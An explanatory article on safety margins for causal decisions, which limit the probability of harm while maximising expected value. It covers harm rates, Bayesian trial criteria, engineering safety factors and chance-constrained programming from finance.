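# Safety margins for causal decisions: limiting the probability of harm while maximising expected value

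## The rule and the probabilities it can refer to

A safety margin for causal decisions is a limit on the probability of harm, which a decision-maker adds to the usual aim of doing the most good on average. The decision-maker sets aside every intervention whose probability of harm exceeds the limit, then picks the one with the highest expected value from those that remain. The idea borrows from engineering, where a designer builds a structure stronger than its load requires and calls the ratio of strength to load the safety factor. In symbols, the rule is:

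maximise E[U(a)] over the available actions a, subject to P(harm from a relative to the baseline) ≤ α

Here U(a) is the value of what follows from action a, and its expected value, E[U(a)], is the average of that value over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The baseline is the action or policy against which harm is measured, usually the status quo or no treatment. The harm limit α is the highest probability of harm that the rule allows. Optimisation specialists call this kind of requirement a chance constraint. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) studies a closely related rule for medicine and social policy, which selects the change to a current policy that most improves the average outcome while keeping worst-case harm to individuals below a fixed level.

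Researchers use "probability of harm" in at least three senses, and the same intervention can stay within the limit under one sense and exceed it under another. Telling them apart requires a few terms from causal inference.

### Interventions and potential outcomes

An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. A randomised trial does this by assigning a drug at random instead of letting patients or doctors choose. An observational study compares people who took the drug with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the two kinds of study give opposite results. In the trial, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. In an observational study of the same population, 40%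 of those who take the treatment recover, compared with 47% of those who do not. Someone who saw only the observational study would conclude that the treatment is harmful. Both sets of figures can be true because the patients who chose treatment had a poor prognosis, and only 10% of them would have recovered without it.

The phrase "would have recovered" refers to a potential outcome. Each person has one potential outcome for every available action. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets these out in a table with a row for each person and a column for each action. An investigator sees only half the entries, because nobody can both take a treatment and go without it. The effect on an individual is the difference between the two entries in their row, so it can't be observed. The average effect is the mean of these differences, which equals the difference between the two column averages.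 It can be estimated because randomisation provides a fair sample of each column. In the hypothetical trial, it is 49 − 21 = 28 percentage points.

To calculate expected value, the decision-maker must also judge how much the outcomes matter. If recovery is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, treating has an expected value of 0.49 and the baseline has 0.21, so a decision-maker who maximises expected value treats. With values this simple, treating has the higher expected value whenever its average effect is positive. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that in classical decision theory a rational agent maximises expected value. The harm limit departs from this rule, and how far it departs depends on which probability the decision-maker limits.

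### The harm rate

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) considers an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Suppose also that nothing observable shows in advance who will benefit and who will be harmed. If each benefit counts as +1 and each harm as −1, the average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A decision-maker who looks only at expected value therefore treats everyone, with full confidence if the figures are certain, even though this leaves 40% of the group worse off than they would have been without the intervention.

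That share is the harm rate. Jin and Egami require the probability that a new person's outcome is worse under the policy than under the baseline to be at most α. If the policy is then applied to m new people, the expected number it harms is at most mα. They point out a loophole: because the harm rate includes everyone, treated or not, treating people at random with probability α satisfies any limit. In the 60/40 group, a 10% limit would permit treating a randomly chosen quarter, since 40% of a quarter is 10%. The people treated would still face a 40% chance of harm.

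A harm rate also doesn't measure the size of the harm. An intervention that gives 95% of people a benefit of 1 and the other 5% a loss of 15 has the same average effect as the 60/40 case, +0.2, and passes a 10% limit. If the loss were 30, the average effect would be negative, but the intervention would still pass the limit, and only the expected-value half of the rule would reject it.

The average effect of a change is little guide to its harm rate. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website test in which half of the users shown each version of a page click, so the average effect is zero. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, which would be a harm rate of 50%. If all four combinations of the two outcomes are equally common, the harm rate is 25%. Kallus proves that even unlimited data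 from a perfect trial cannot show which of these is true, unless the outcome under one of the actions is certain for people with given characteristics.

### The probability of a worse average

Now suppose an intervention affects everyone alike, and a study estimates its effect at +2 with a standard error of 1.5 (the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth). We can turn this into a probability by assuming that the errors are normally distributed and that the analyst considered every size of effect equally plausible before the study (a flat prior). The estimate is 2/1.5 = 1.33 standard errors above zero, and about 9% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.33 standard errors below its mean. The true average effect therefore has about a 9% probability of being negative, so the intervention passes a 10% limit and fails a 5% one.

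Everyone responds in the same way in this case, so the harm rate is either zero or 100%, and the probability that it is 100% is 9%. More data would reduce that uncertainty. In the 60/40 case, the probability of a worse average is zero and the harm rate is known to be 40%. A 10% limit on the probability of a worse average therefore allows both interventions, while a 10% limit on the harm rate blocks the 60/40 one. For a single patient who knows nothing further, 9% and 40% are the same kind of risk, but they differ for a health service, which runs a small risk of harming all its patients together in the first case and is certain to harm a large minority in the second.

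Drug regulation has a criterion of this second type. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes it using Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities and updates them with data. A trial succeeds if Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the effect across the population, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. If a is zero, the criterion limits the probability of a worse average, and α is 1 − c. The guidance gives the example of a drug with a 0.98 probability of working, and so a 0.02 probability of not working. It leaves open whether 0.02 is small enough in a given context.

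Such a probability depends partly on the prior. In the example above, a sceptical prior centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 2, would lower the estimate from 2 to about 1.3. The probability of a worse average would rise to about 14%, over the 10% limit, even though the data are the same. The FDA suggests that a sceptical prior may be appropriate for a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed.

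### The procedure error rate

The remaining sense of "probability of harm" is the frequency with which a decision procedure, over repeated samples, approves an intervention that is worse than the baseline. This probability is a property of the procedure and is not defined for a single intervention. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains the distinction using interval estimates. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Claiming that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in a particular computed interval requires a prior.

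With the same standard error of 1.5 and a flat prior, the procedure "approve whenever the probability of a worse average is at most 10%" approves every estimate above about 1.92. The estimate for an intervention with no effect will exceed this threshold by chance 10% of the time, and the estimate for one with a true effect of −1 will do so about 2.6% of the time. Statisticians usually quote the figure for an intervention with no effect, the Type I error rate, because it is the highest among interventions that bring no benefit.

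The 10% limit and the 10% error rate match here because the prior is flat. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) gives a short derivation showing that, with normal data of known variance and a flat prior, the probability of a positive effect equals one minus the one-sided p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the effect were zero. This is probably one reason people confuse the two.

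*On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) shows how badly the match breaks down with an informative prior, using a reanalysis of the CULPRIT-SHOCK trial. The trial randomised 706 patients whose heart attacks had sent them into shock. Doctors either reopened only the artery responsible or treated all the significantly blocked arteries at once. After a year, 50.0% of the first group had died or needed renal-replacement therapy, against 56.9% of the second. Starting from uninformative priors, Yang and colleagues found a 96.5% probability that treating the single artery was better on average, and so a 3.5% probability that it was worse. Holding the procedure error rate to 2.5% required a 97.5% probability of benefit, which the trial did not reach.

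They then set the threshold so that no more than 2.5% of approvals should be wrong, given the effects expected from an earlier patient registry. When they also used that registry for the analysis prior, the required probability dropped to 0.8145 and the trial passed with 0.966. The same procedure would approve a treatment with no effect 21.8% of the time. The evidence was nearly the same in both analyses, and the verdict changed because the definition of "error" had changed. The pass depends on the registry, which included only 37 patients who had several arteries treated at once, although the trial still passed under most of the less favourable priors they tried.

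Readers easily mistake the share of approvals that are wrong for the procedure error rate. The FDA distinguishes the two by what each takes as given, which is a positive conclusion for the first (Bayesian) figure and an ineffective drug for the second (traditional) one. In an illustration using figures from Yang and colleagues, a procedure approves 80% of effective treatments and 2% of ineffective ones. If half of all candidates work, 2.4% of its approvals are mistakes. If only one candidate in ten works, the same procedure's share of mistaken approvals is 18%.

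### The baseline

All of these probabilities compare an action with something else, so Scauda and colleagues regard a reference policy as necessary. Their reference policy can be a mixture, in which different people are already on different treatments and each person's harm is measured against that person's current treatment.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses an invented tuberculosis example to show how much the choice of baseline can matter. With no treatment, a sixth of patients with latent infection die within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics prevent every death and cure half the patients, with side effects, but leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave five-sixths with a less severe form of resistance. On a scale from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side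 effects, all three options have the same expected value, 3.5. Weak antibiotics harm at most half of patients compared with strong antibiotics, but at least two-thirds compared with no treatment. Even a 50% limit on the probability of harm, which is far higher than anyone would set, would therefore allow weak antibiotics if the baseline were strong antibiotics and rule them out if it were no treatment.

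Keeping the baseline has a harm probability of zero by definition, so the rule always permits at least one option. But the constraint also leaves out people whom the baseline hurts. The untreated sixth who die of tuberculosis count only in the expected value. Sarvet and Stensrud object to definitions of harm that privilege "no treatment" in this way, because such definitions give more weight to a death that treatment causes than to a death that treatment would have prevented. Their objection is part of a wider dispute over whether harm to individuals should count separately at all.

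A 10% limit on the harm rate would also lock in the existing policy on the 60/40 intervention, whatever that policy is. If the intervention were not in use, nobody could introduce it, because it would harm 40% of people. If it were already in general use, nobody could withdraw it, because withdrawal would harm the 60% who benefit.

### Evidence that bears on the rule

Formal argument can establish what follows from a given limit and set of assumptions, such as the match between p-values and flat-prior probabilities, but not whether the assumptions hold for a particular drug or programme. Trials provide the average effect and, with a prior, the probability that the average is worse. They provide only a range for the harm rate, though a range may be enough for a decision. In Watson and Beckers's hypothetical trial, with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, the harm rate could be anything from zero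 to 21%, and adding the observational study lowers the top of the range to 16%. If the limit is 20%, the trial alone doesn't show whether the treatment meets it, but the two studies together show that it does, even though the exact harm rate is unknown.

In a simulation, the investigator sets both potential outcomes for each person, so they can count the people harmed directly and rerun a procedure thousands of times to measure its error rate. The results apply to real people only to the extent that the simulated population resembles them. Records of limits in use show what institutions have been willing to accept. For example, the FDA reports that conventional drug trials almost always hold the one-sided Type I error rate to 0.025. Such records can also reveal treatments that did worse on average than their approval implied, but they cannot be used to calculate a harm rate because each patient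 experienced only one of the potential outcomes.

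## What a safety margin does in engineering

Engineers express a safety reserve either as a ratio, called a safety factor, or as a difference, called a safety margin in the narrow sense. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the largest load its designer expects. Air traffic controllers use a safety margin when they keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates numerical safety factors to about the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, for example, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension.

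Engineers arrived at safety factors largely through experience. According to the structural engineer Galambos, the factors evolved from past successes and failures and from research on how structures behave. *EN 1990:2002*, the British Standards Institution's edition of the European code for structural design, gives long building experience as the main basis for most of its factors.

### From the factor to a failure probability

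A designer knows neither the strength nor the load exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and wind from year to year. Call the strength R and the load S. The margin is M = R − S, and the structure fails if M falls to zero or below. If strength and load vary independently, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the reliability index is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation:

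β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

The index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. If strength and load also follow normal distributions, the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An index of 1.28 corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 10, 2.32 to 1 in 100, and 3.72 to 1 in 10,000.

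Suppose two beams each have a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, so both have a safety factor of 1.5. For the first beam, strength and load both have a standard deviation of 10. Its reliability index is 50/14.1 = 3.54, and its failure probability is about 0.02%. For the second, the standard deviations are 25 for strength and 20 for load. Its index is 50/32.0 = 1.56, and its failure probability is about 6%, roughly 300 times as high, although the safety factor is the same.

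The factor is less crude in practice than averages suggest, because designers usually compare a cautiously low strength with a cautiously high load. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the typical choices as the strength that only 5% of cases fall below and the load that only 5% exceed. With these values, the first beam has a ratio of 1.15 and the second 0.82, so the second beam would not meet even a required ratio of 1. Lacasse, Nadim and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Assessment and Management for Geotechnical Design of Offshore Installations*, regard this as a partial remedy, because engineers choose the cautious values subjectively.

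Real structures show the same mismatch. Lacasse (2016), in *Hazard, Risk and Reliability in Geotechnical Practice*, cites Høeg and Murarka's 1974 analysis of a retaining wall. The wall had a safety factor of 1.6 against sliding (failure probability 0.26%), 1.9 against overturning (0.007%) and 3.7 against failure of the ground beneath it (1.26%). Ground failure was the most likely of the three, even though it had the largest safety factor.

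More information can lower a structure's safety factor and its probability of failure at the same time. Lacasse and Nadim (1998), in *Risk and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering*, describe the most heavily loaded foundation pile of a North Sea platform. Its safety factor was 1.73 on the information available in 1975, before installation. By 1993 engineers had taken new soil samples, run better strength tests and revised the loads, and the factor came out at 1.39, below the required 1.50. But the new data also reduced the uncertainty about soil and waves, so the estimated probability that the pile would fail in a storm of the size expected once a century fell from 2% to 0.8%.

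The probability of a worse average is calculated the same way. The hypothetical intervention with an estimated effect of +2 and a standard error of 1.5 has an index of 2/1.5 = 1.33, so its probability of a worse average is Φ(−1.33), the 9% already given. Limiting that probability to 10% means requiring an index of at least 1.28.

### The case for designing to a probability

If strength and load both vary, so does their ratio. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes that a single value of the safety factor is significant in engineering only as a marker of where the distribution of ratios lies. It argues that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the conventional one. The geotechnical engineer J. M. Duncan, quoted by Lacasse and colleagues, made a more practical complaint in 2000. He said it is "not logical" to apply one factor to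 conditions with widely varying uncertainty, as engineers often do because of regulation and tradition.

Lacasse shows that a uniform safety factor can be wasteful with some calculation methods and too low with others. An oil company planned pile foundations at three offshore sites and required a factor of 1.5 with each of four newer methods for calculating how much load a pile can carry. Lacasse then worked out the factor each method needed to keep the annual failure probability below 1 in 10,000. NGI-05 needed only 1.20 to 1.35, depending on the site. Fugro-05 needed 1.31 in clay but 1.72 in sand, and the older industry method needed 2.36 in sand. Under NGI-05, designing to that probability limit shortened the piles from 90 to 75 metres at the clay site and from 51 to 27 metres at the sandy one.

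This is a good argument for setting a limit on a probability when the decision-maker can estimate that probability well. The savings depended on measuring how wrong the calculation methods tend to be. Engineers had loaded test piles and compared their measured and predicted capacities. Over 44 comparisons the ratio averaged 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and Lacasse included that spread in the probability calculation along with the variation in soil and waves. Model error still had the most influence on the results, especially in sand.

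### Dangers without a meaningful probability

Hansson, a philosopher of technology, argues that safe design requires more than reducing calculated risk. He identifies four practices common to many branches of engineering: removing hazards at the source, applying safety factors, building in mechanisms that shut a system down when something goes wrong, and arranging several independent barriers. He holds that at least two of these, safety factors and independent barriers, address uncertainty as well as risk. In decision theory, "risk" means that the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" means that they are not.

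In standard accounts of structural mechanics, which Hansson follows, safety factors protect against five dangers: higher loads than the designer foresaw, worse materials, imperfect theories of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can describe the variation in loads and materials, at least near the middle of the distribution. The other three dangers are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

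Even for loads and materials, there are often too few measurements to show which distribution applies, so the probabilities of extreme values are uncertain. If the beams' strength and load are lognormal (normal after taking logarithms) instead of normal, with the same means and standard deviations, the second beam's failure probability changes only from 5.9% to 5.6%, while the first beam's rises from 0.020% to 0.033%. If the first beam's mean strength were 200, its failure probability would be about 270 times as high with lognormal distributions as with normal ones. Not knowing the distribution matters less for a harm limit of 5% or 10% than for the tiny probabilities common in engineering, but an error in the mean matters at any level.

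Hansson's main example is a hypothetical ship that is practically unsinkable, according to a risk analysis. By the same analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, so the money would do more good elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and having no lifeboats would then be disastrous.

A defender of probabilistic design can agree that a ship should carry lifeboats without accepting Hansson's argument for them. Suppose the analysis gives a 1 in a billion chance of sinking, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure, and lifeboats may be worth their cost. The dispute is over whether the "1 in 1,000" means anything. In *Reliability based structural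 design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) holds that a Bayesian analysis should in principle be able to handle all the uncertainties, but observes that engineers also rely on robust design and quality assurance. Hansson's position is incomplete too, because the chance of an unknown error is a reason to have some lifeboats but doesn't determine how many to buy or how large a safety factor should be.

The pile tests show that engineers can put a probability on imperfect theory, one of Hansson's dangers, when they have enough tests to compare with predictions. It is harder to do this for unknown ways of failing and human error. BSI calls the failure probabilities in its code "notional", and warns that the index may not indicate how often structures fail because it leaves out human error. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* reports that two probabilistic codes that are about equally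 well justified can imply costs of failure that differ by orders of magnitude. But safety factors may also be poor protection against human error. Thorburn and MacArthur consider gross error in design or construction the greatest risk to the public, and think that too much attention to safety factors disguises it.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications uncertainty prevents it from yielding an objective probability of failure. They think safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. Lacasse and Nadim, who argue for wider use of probability, also describe it as adding to conventional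 analysis rather than replacing it.

Despite its name, a safety margin for causal decisions belongs with probabilistic design. It limits a probability calculated from a model, so it covers only the dangers that the model includes. The 9% above allows for sampling error, but not for patients who dropped out of the trial because they felt worse, or for a population that differs from the one in the study. The equivalent of a safety factor would be an extra allowance on top of the limit, such as the margins some statisticians use against hidden bias.

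### A method for deciding

A different objection to safety margins of any kind comes from expected-value theory. If one option is better once everything is counted, including the risk, there is no reason to choose another. Clausen and Cantwell answer by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes a decision correct, from a decision method, which is a procedure for reaching one. Someone can hold that the right action is the one with the highest expected value and still think it a bad idea to calculate expected values while driving on the motorway.

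Clausen and Cantwell's example of a safety margin is the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule takes into account reaction times, braking performance, and the value of arriving early relative to that of arriving alive, but the driver only has to count seconds. Two seconds would leave too little room for slow reactions, and four would add little because three is already safe enough. Clausen and Cantwell connect this to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. They concede that satisficing faces serious objections as a criterion of rightness, since it allows people to choose what they know to be worse.

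One version they discuss applies the "good enough" test to a single quality. For example, once a drug is safe enough, its developers stop looking for safer ones and try to make it cheaper. They think this is particularly useful when values such as health and cost are hard to compare. The harm limit closely resembles this version, because the decision-maker first rules out options that aren't safe enough and then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value.

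A decision-maker who believes that people have a special claim not to be harmed can defend the limit on moral grounds, but defending it as a method requires evidence that people who follow it make better decisions than people who trust their expected-value estimates, given the mistakes in those estimates. A new limit has no history of use that could provide such evidence. Clausen and Cantwell suggest that old safety factors may have a partial defence of this sort, since engineers adjusted them over the years in response to events, even if nobody now remembers all the reasons.

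A simple safety factor is not always cautious, either. Toxicologists often start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive than animals. They often divide by another 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. In an invented example, Clausen and Cantwell take a dose of 4 milligrams per kilogram that did not blind rats. After dividing by 10 for the difference between species, any dose below 0.4 counts as safe. But a statistical analysis of the same data gives a range of about 0.15 to 33 for the highest harmless dose in humans, with at least 90% confidence. A dose of 0.3 would therefore pass the factor rule, even though the data don't rule out that it causes blindness.

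### Load and strength in an intervention

To apply a safety margin to an intervention, we need counterparts to strength and load. A literal safety factor might divide the expected benefit by the expected harm. The 60/40 intervention would then score 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the same as the two beams, and we could not tell from the score that its harm rate is 40%.

The harm rate requires a comparison for each person. The outcome with the intervention is the strength, the outcome under the baseline is the load, and the margin is the individual effect. "Failure" means that the margin is negative. Here the engineer has an advantage, because it is usually reasonable to assume that a beam's strength has nothing to do with the wind. A person's two outcomes have many causes in common: a patient in good general health is likely to do well with or without treatment. When strength and load have a correlation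 ρ, the standard deviation of the margin becomes

√(σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S)

If the second beam's figures described patients, the average outcome would be 150 with treatment and 100 without it. Assuming the two outcomes are jointly normal, a correlation of 1 in this formula gives the treatment effect a standard deviation of 5, and almost nobody is harmed. With a correlation of −1, the standard deviation is 45 and 13% of patients are harmed. The 6% from the beam calculation holds only if the correlation is zero, and a trial can't show whether it is.

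The analogy fits the probability of a worse average much better. Strength corresponds to the average outcome with the intervention, load corresponds to the average outcome under the baseline, and the spread comes from the investigator's uncertainty about the two averages. A larger trial reduces this spread, as new soil samples did for the North Sea pile.

However, the engineer's remedy for an unsafe design has no direct counterpart in causal decisions. If a beam fails the test, the engineer specifies a thicker one, but a decision-maker can seldom make a treatment more effective and must instead collect more data, lower the dose, treat fewer people or keep the baseline.

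One failure can also matter less among several decisions than among the parts of an engineered system. *Reliability*, by the engineers' committee JCSS, distinguishes the reliability of a component from that of a whole system, and in some systems the failure of one part soon brings down the rest. Lacasse applies this to the New Orleans levees by treating them as 560 independent one-kilometre stretches. If each has a 1% chance of being overtopped in a year, at least one almost certainly will be, and even at 0.1% each the chance is 43%. Similarly, a health service that adopts 20 independent interventions, each with a 5% probability of making the average outcome worse, has a 64% chance of adopting at least one that does harm on average. But one breach can flood a city, while the gains from the other 19 interventions may easily outweigh the loss from one. Limiting the probability of harm for each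 intervention separately can therefore be stricter than the service's overall results require.

### Where the analogy fails

A thicker beam costs more but rarely makes a bridge less safe, whereas withholding an intervention can do serious harm. In the hypothetical trial, where 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, the harm rate could be as high as 21%. A cautious decision-maker with a 10% limit on the harm rate would therefore refuse the treatment, and 28 fewer patients in every 100 would recover. The engineer's habit of erring on the side of strength doesn't help here, because both giving and withholding the treatment can harm patients.

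A structure's own weight can hold it down or tip it over, so when designers check whether it will stay upright, BSI recommends multiplying the weight by 1.10 where it is unfavourable and by 0.90 where it is favourable. The equivalent for an intervention would be to make pessimistic assumptions about both acting and not acting. The harm limit applies them only to acting, since it never rules out the baseline.

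Smaller doses of an intervention aren't always safer either. Clausen and Cantwell point out that the toxicologists' rule assumes that lowering a dose never increases the risk, which some toxicologists dispute for certain substances. In the invented tuberculosis example, the weak antibiotics leave more patients with a resistant infection than the strong ones do, although the resistance is less severe.

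Human behaviour can undo a margin even in engineering. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drive faster or brake later. Lacasse (2022) describes how stabilising a slope makes a landslide less likely but can encourage people to build there, so that a landslide would kill more people and the total risk may rise. In both cases the safety measure changes the load. Social interventions are more vulnerable to this than beams because they work through people, who can respond to them.

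Another difference is that engineers can test a beam or a pile by loading it until it breaks, and BSI's code includes guidance on using such tests in design. An education ministry can't enlarge classes until pupils stop learning to find out how much reserve its schools had. The contrast is weaker for complete structures. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most never collapse, so engineers generally don't know their real reserves of strength.

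When a structure collapses, everyone can see that the load exceeded its strength, and engineers can revise their safety factors. But if a harm limit allows too many individual injuries, people may never find out, because doctors often can't tell whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

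## Adding a probability limit to expected-value maximisation

The mathematics of the harm limit comes from finance and operations research (the study of planning problems such as production and stock control). In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule for investors. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, describe the rule as choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, where disaster means ending up with less than a preselected amount of wealth. The only requirement on the expected outcome is that it must not fall below the disaster level.

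Roy's rule selects the safest option, whereas the harm limit only requires an option to be safe enough. That idea comes from A. Charnes and W. W. Cooper, who set out chance constraints in *Chance-Constrained Programming* in 1959. In *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, Arzac (1974) applies it to investors, who maximise expected wealth subject to a probability of at most α that wealth falls below a "survival" level. Replacing the survival level with the baseline gives the harm limit.

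### The normal case

Suppose the effect of an intervention, compared with the baseline, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As with the engineer's margin, the probability that it is negative is Φ(−μ/σ). Since 5% of a standard normal distribution lies below −1.645,

P(effect < 0) ≤ 5% exactly when μ ≥ 1.645σ

*Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) calls a condition like this a deterministic equivalent, because it no longer contains any random variables. A limit that must hold for many possible distributions requires a higher mean than this condition does.

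The formula limits the probability that the average outcome gets worse if σ measures uncertainty about the average effect, but it limits the harm rate if σ measures variation between people.

Suppose two interventions have normally distributed effects, and harm means an effect below zero. Intervention A has a mean effect of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, while B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If we maximise expected value alone, we choose A. But A's mean is 1.25 standard deviations above zero, so its probability of harm is 10.6%, which exceeds a 5% limit. B's mean is 2 standard deviations above zero, so its probability of harm is 2.3%, and we choose B under the limit.

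Reducing the dose of A doesn't lower the probability of harm. If half a dose has half the effect, its mean is 5, its standard deviation is 4 and the ratio is still 1.25. A smaller dose would help if "harm" meant a loss larger than some tolerable amount, as in Roy's rule. With a tolerable loss of 2, a 60% dose of A would have a 4.8% probability of harm and would meet the limit.

Combining A with B does help. Suppose a funder can split a budget between them, and their effects are independent and proportional to the money each receives.

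| Share of budget for A | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (B alone) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 13.5% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.9% |
| 40% | 6.4 | 3.4 | 3.1% |
| 53.6% | 7.2 | 4.4 | 5.0% |
| 100% (A alone) | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.6% |

The 5% limit leads to the 53.6% split, while Roy's rule leads to the 13.5% split, which has the lowest probability of harm. With normal distributions, Roy's rule amounts to maximising μ/σ, which engineers call the reliability index. Investors call it the Sharpe ratio, as Pav (2015) notes in *Safety Third*.

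### From a limit to a price

Instead of limiting the probability of harm, a decision-maker can put a price on it and choose the option with the highest

E[U(a)] − k × P(harm from a)

Here k is the penalty, in units of expected value, for going from no chance of harm to certain harm. If the funder must choose A or B outright, the two tie at k = 6/0.083, or about 72, because A has 6 more units of expected value than B and 8.3 percentage points more risk. The funder chooses B if k is between 72 and 176, as it would under the 5% limit. It chooses A if k is lower and the baseline if k is higher.

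The Lagrange multiplier, which links the two forms, is the rate at which the best attainable expected value rises as the limit loosens. If the funder can split the budget and the limit is 2%, the best split gives 31% of the budget to A and has an expected value of 5.89. Loosening the limit to 2.1% raises that value to 5.94, so the multiplier is about 54. A funder with no limit who applied a penalty of k = 54 would choose the same split.

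If an option maximises expected value minus a penalty proportional to its probability of harm, it also maximises expected value under some limit on that probability. To see this, set the limit at the option's own probability of harm. Any option with a higher expected value and no greater probability of harm would have scored higher after the penalty and been chosen instead, so no such option exists.

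A limit on the probability of ruin can lead to a choice that no fixed penalty on that probability would produce. Arzac gives an example in which an investor can choose among three portfolios, with expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12 and probabilities of ruin of 35%, 55% and 75%. Under a 60% limit, the investor chooses the middle portfolio. If the investor instead maximises expected wealth minus a penalty multiplied by the probability of ruin, the middle portfolio is never the best choice. It beats the safer one only if the penalty is below 0.4, because it offers 0.08 more wealth for 20 more percentage points of risk. It beats the riskier one only if the penalty is above 0.75, because it offers 0.15 less wealth for 20 fewer points of risk.

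Arzac concludes that this can't happen when returns are jointly normal and have means above the survival level. The split budget is a counterexample. The 53.6% split beats A alone only if k is above 50, and beats the 40% split only if k is below 42, so no value of k selects it. As the penalty k falls past about 48, the funder switches directly from a split with a 2.5% probability of harm to A alone. A limit and a penalty can always be set to give the same choice when each extra point of risk adds less expected value than the one before, but in this example each extra point adds more from about 5% upwards.

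A fixed limit also conflicts with expected-utility theory, which derives the maximisation of expected value from a few axioms about rational preference. Arzac identifies two axioms that the limit violates. Continuity implies that a large enough gain can make up for a small enough increase in risk, but under a 5% limit no gain makes up for a risk of 5.1%. Independence requires that someone who prefers B to A also prefer a one-in-three chance of B to a one-in-three chance of A, if the baseline stays in place otherwise. Under the 5% limit, the funder prefers B to A. But one-in-three chances reduce the risks to 0.8% for B and 3.5% for A, so both meet the limit and the funder prefers the chance of A.

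Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, considered someone who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin. He proved that if this person accepts the axioms of expected-utility theory, they must rank options by expected wealth minus a fixed multiple of the probability of ruin. Arzac therefore advises investors who accept the theory not to fix α, the limit on the probability of ruin, in advance. Instead, they should work out the best portfolio for every value of α and then decide how much risk the extra wealth is worth. Some advocates of chance constraints accept that the final choice of α may depend on this trade-off.

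*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* is more critical, calling the method "seriously deficient" for modelling practical decisions. It compares chance constraints with models that include what a planner does after a shortfall and what that costs, and argues that replacing those costs with a probability limit removes much of the practical usefulness. This criticism is strong when someone can estimate the cost of a harm. It is weaker when the people affected can't agree on a cost, although a limit still implies one, since anyone who chooses B over A acts as if k were at least 72.

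### The size of the harm

Option C has a 96% chance of +100 and a 4% chance of −1,000, for an expected value of 96 − 40 = 56. Option D has a 94% chance of +60 and a 6% chance of −1, for an expected value of 56.3. A 5% limit on the probability of harm allows C and rules out D, although D has a slightly higher expected value and its worst outcome is a loss of only 1.

A price on the probability of harm has the same defect, because it charges as much for a loss of 1 as for a loss of 1,000. At any k above 17, C beats D. (Harm aversion avoids this by charging in proportion to the size of each harm.)

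Banks and investment firms have long set limits of this kind using a measure called value at risk. An option's 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that its loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. A 5% harm limit is the same as requiring this amount to be zero or less. D's value at risk is a loss of 1. C's is a gain of 100, because the measure ignores the worst 5% of outcomes, which include C's entire 4% chance of disaster.

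A limit on the probability of a large loss gives decision-makers little reason to care how large that loss would be. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled investors who maximise expected utility but must keep their value at risk under a ceiling. These investors often invested more in risky assets than investors with no ceiling, and so lost more when losses occurred.

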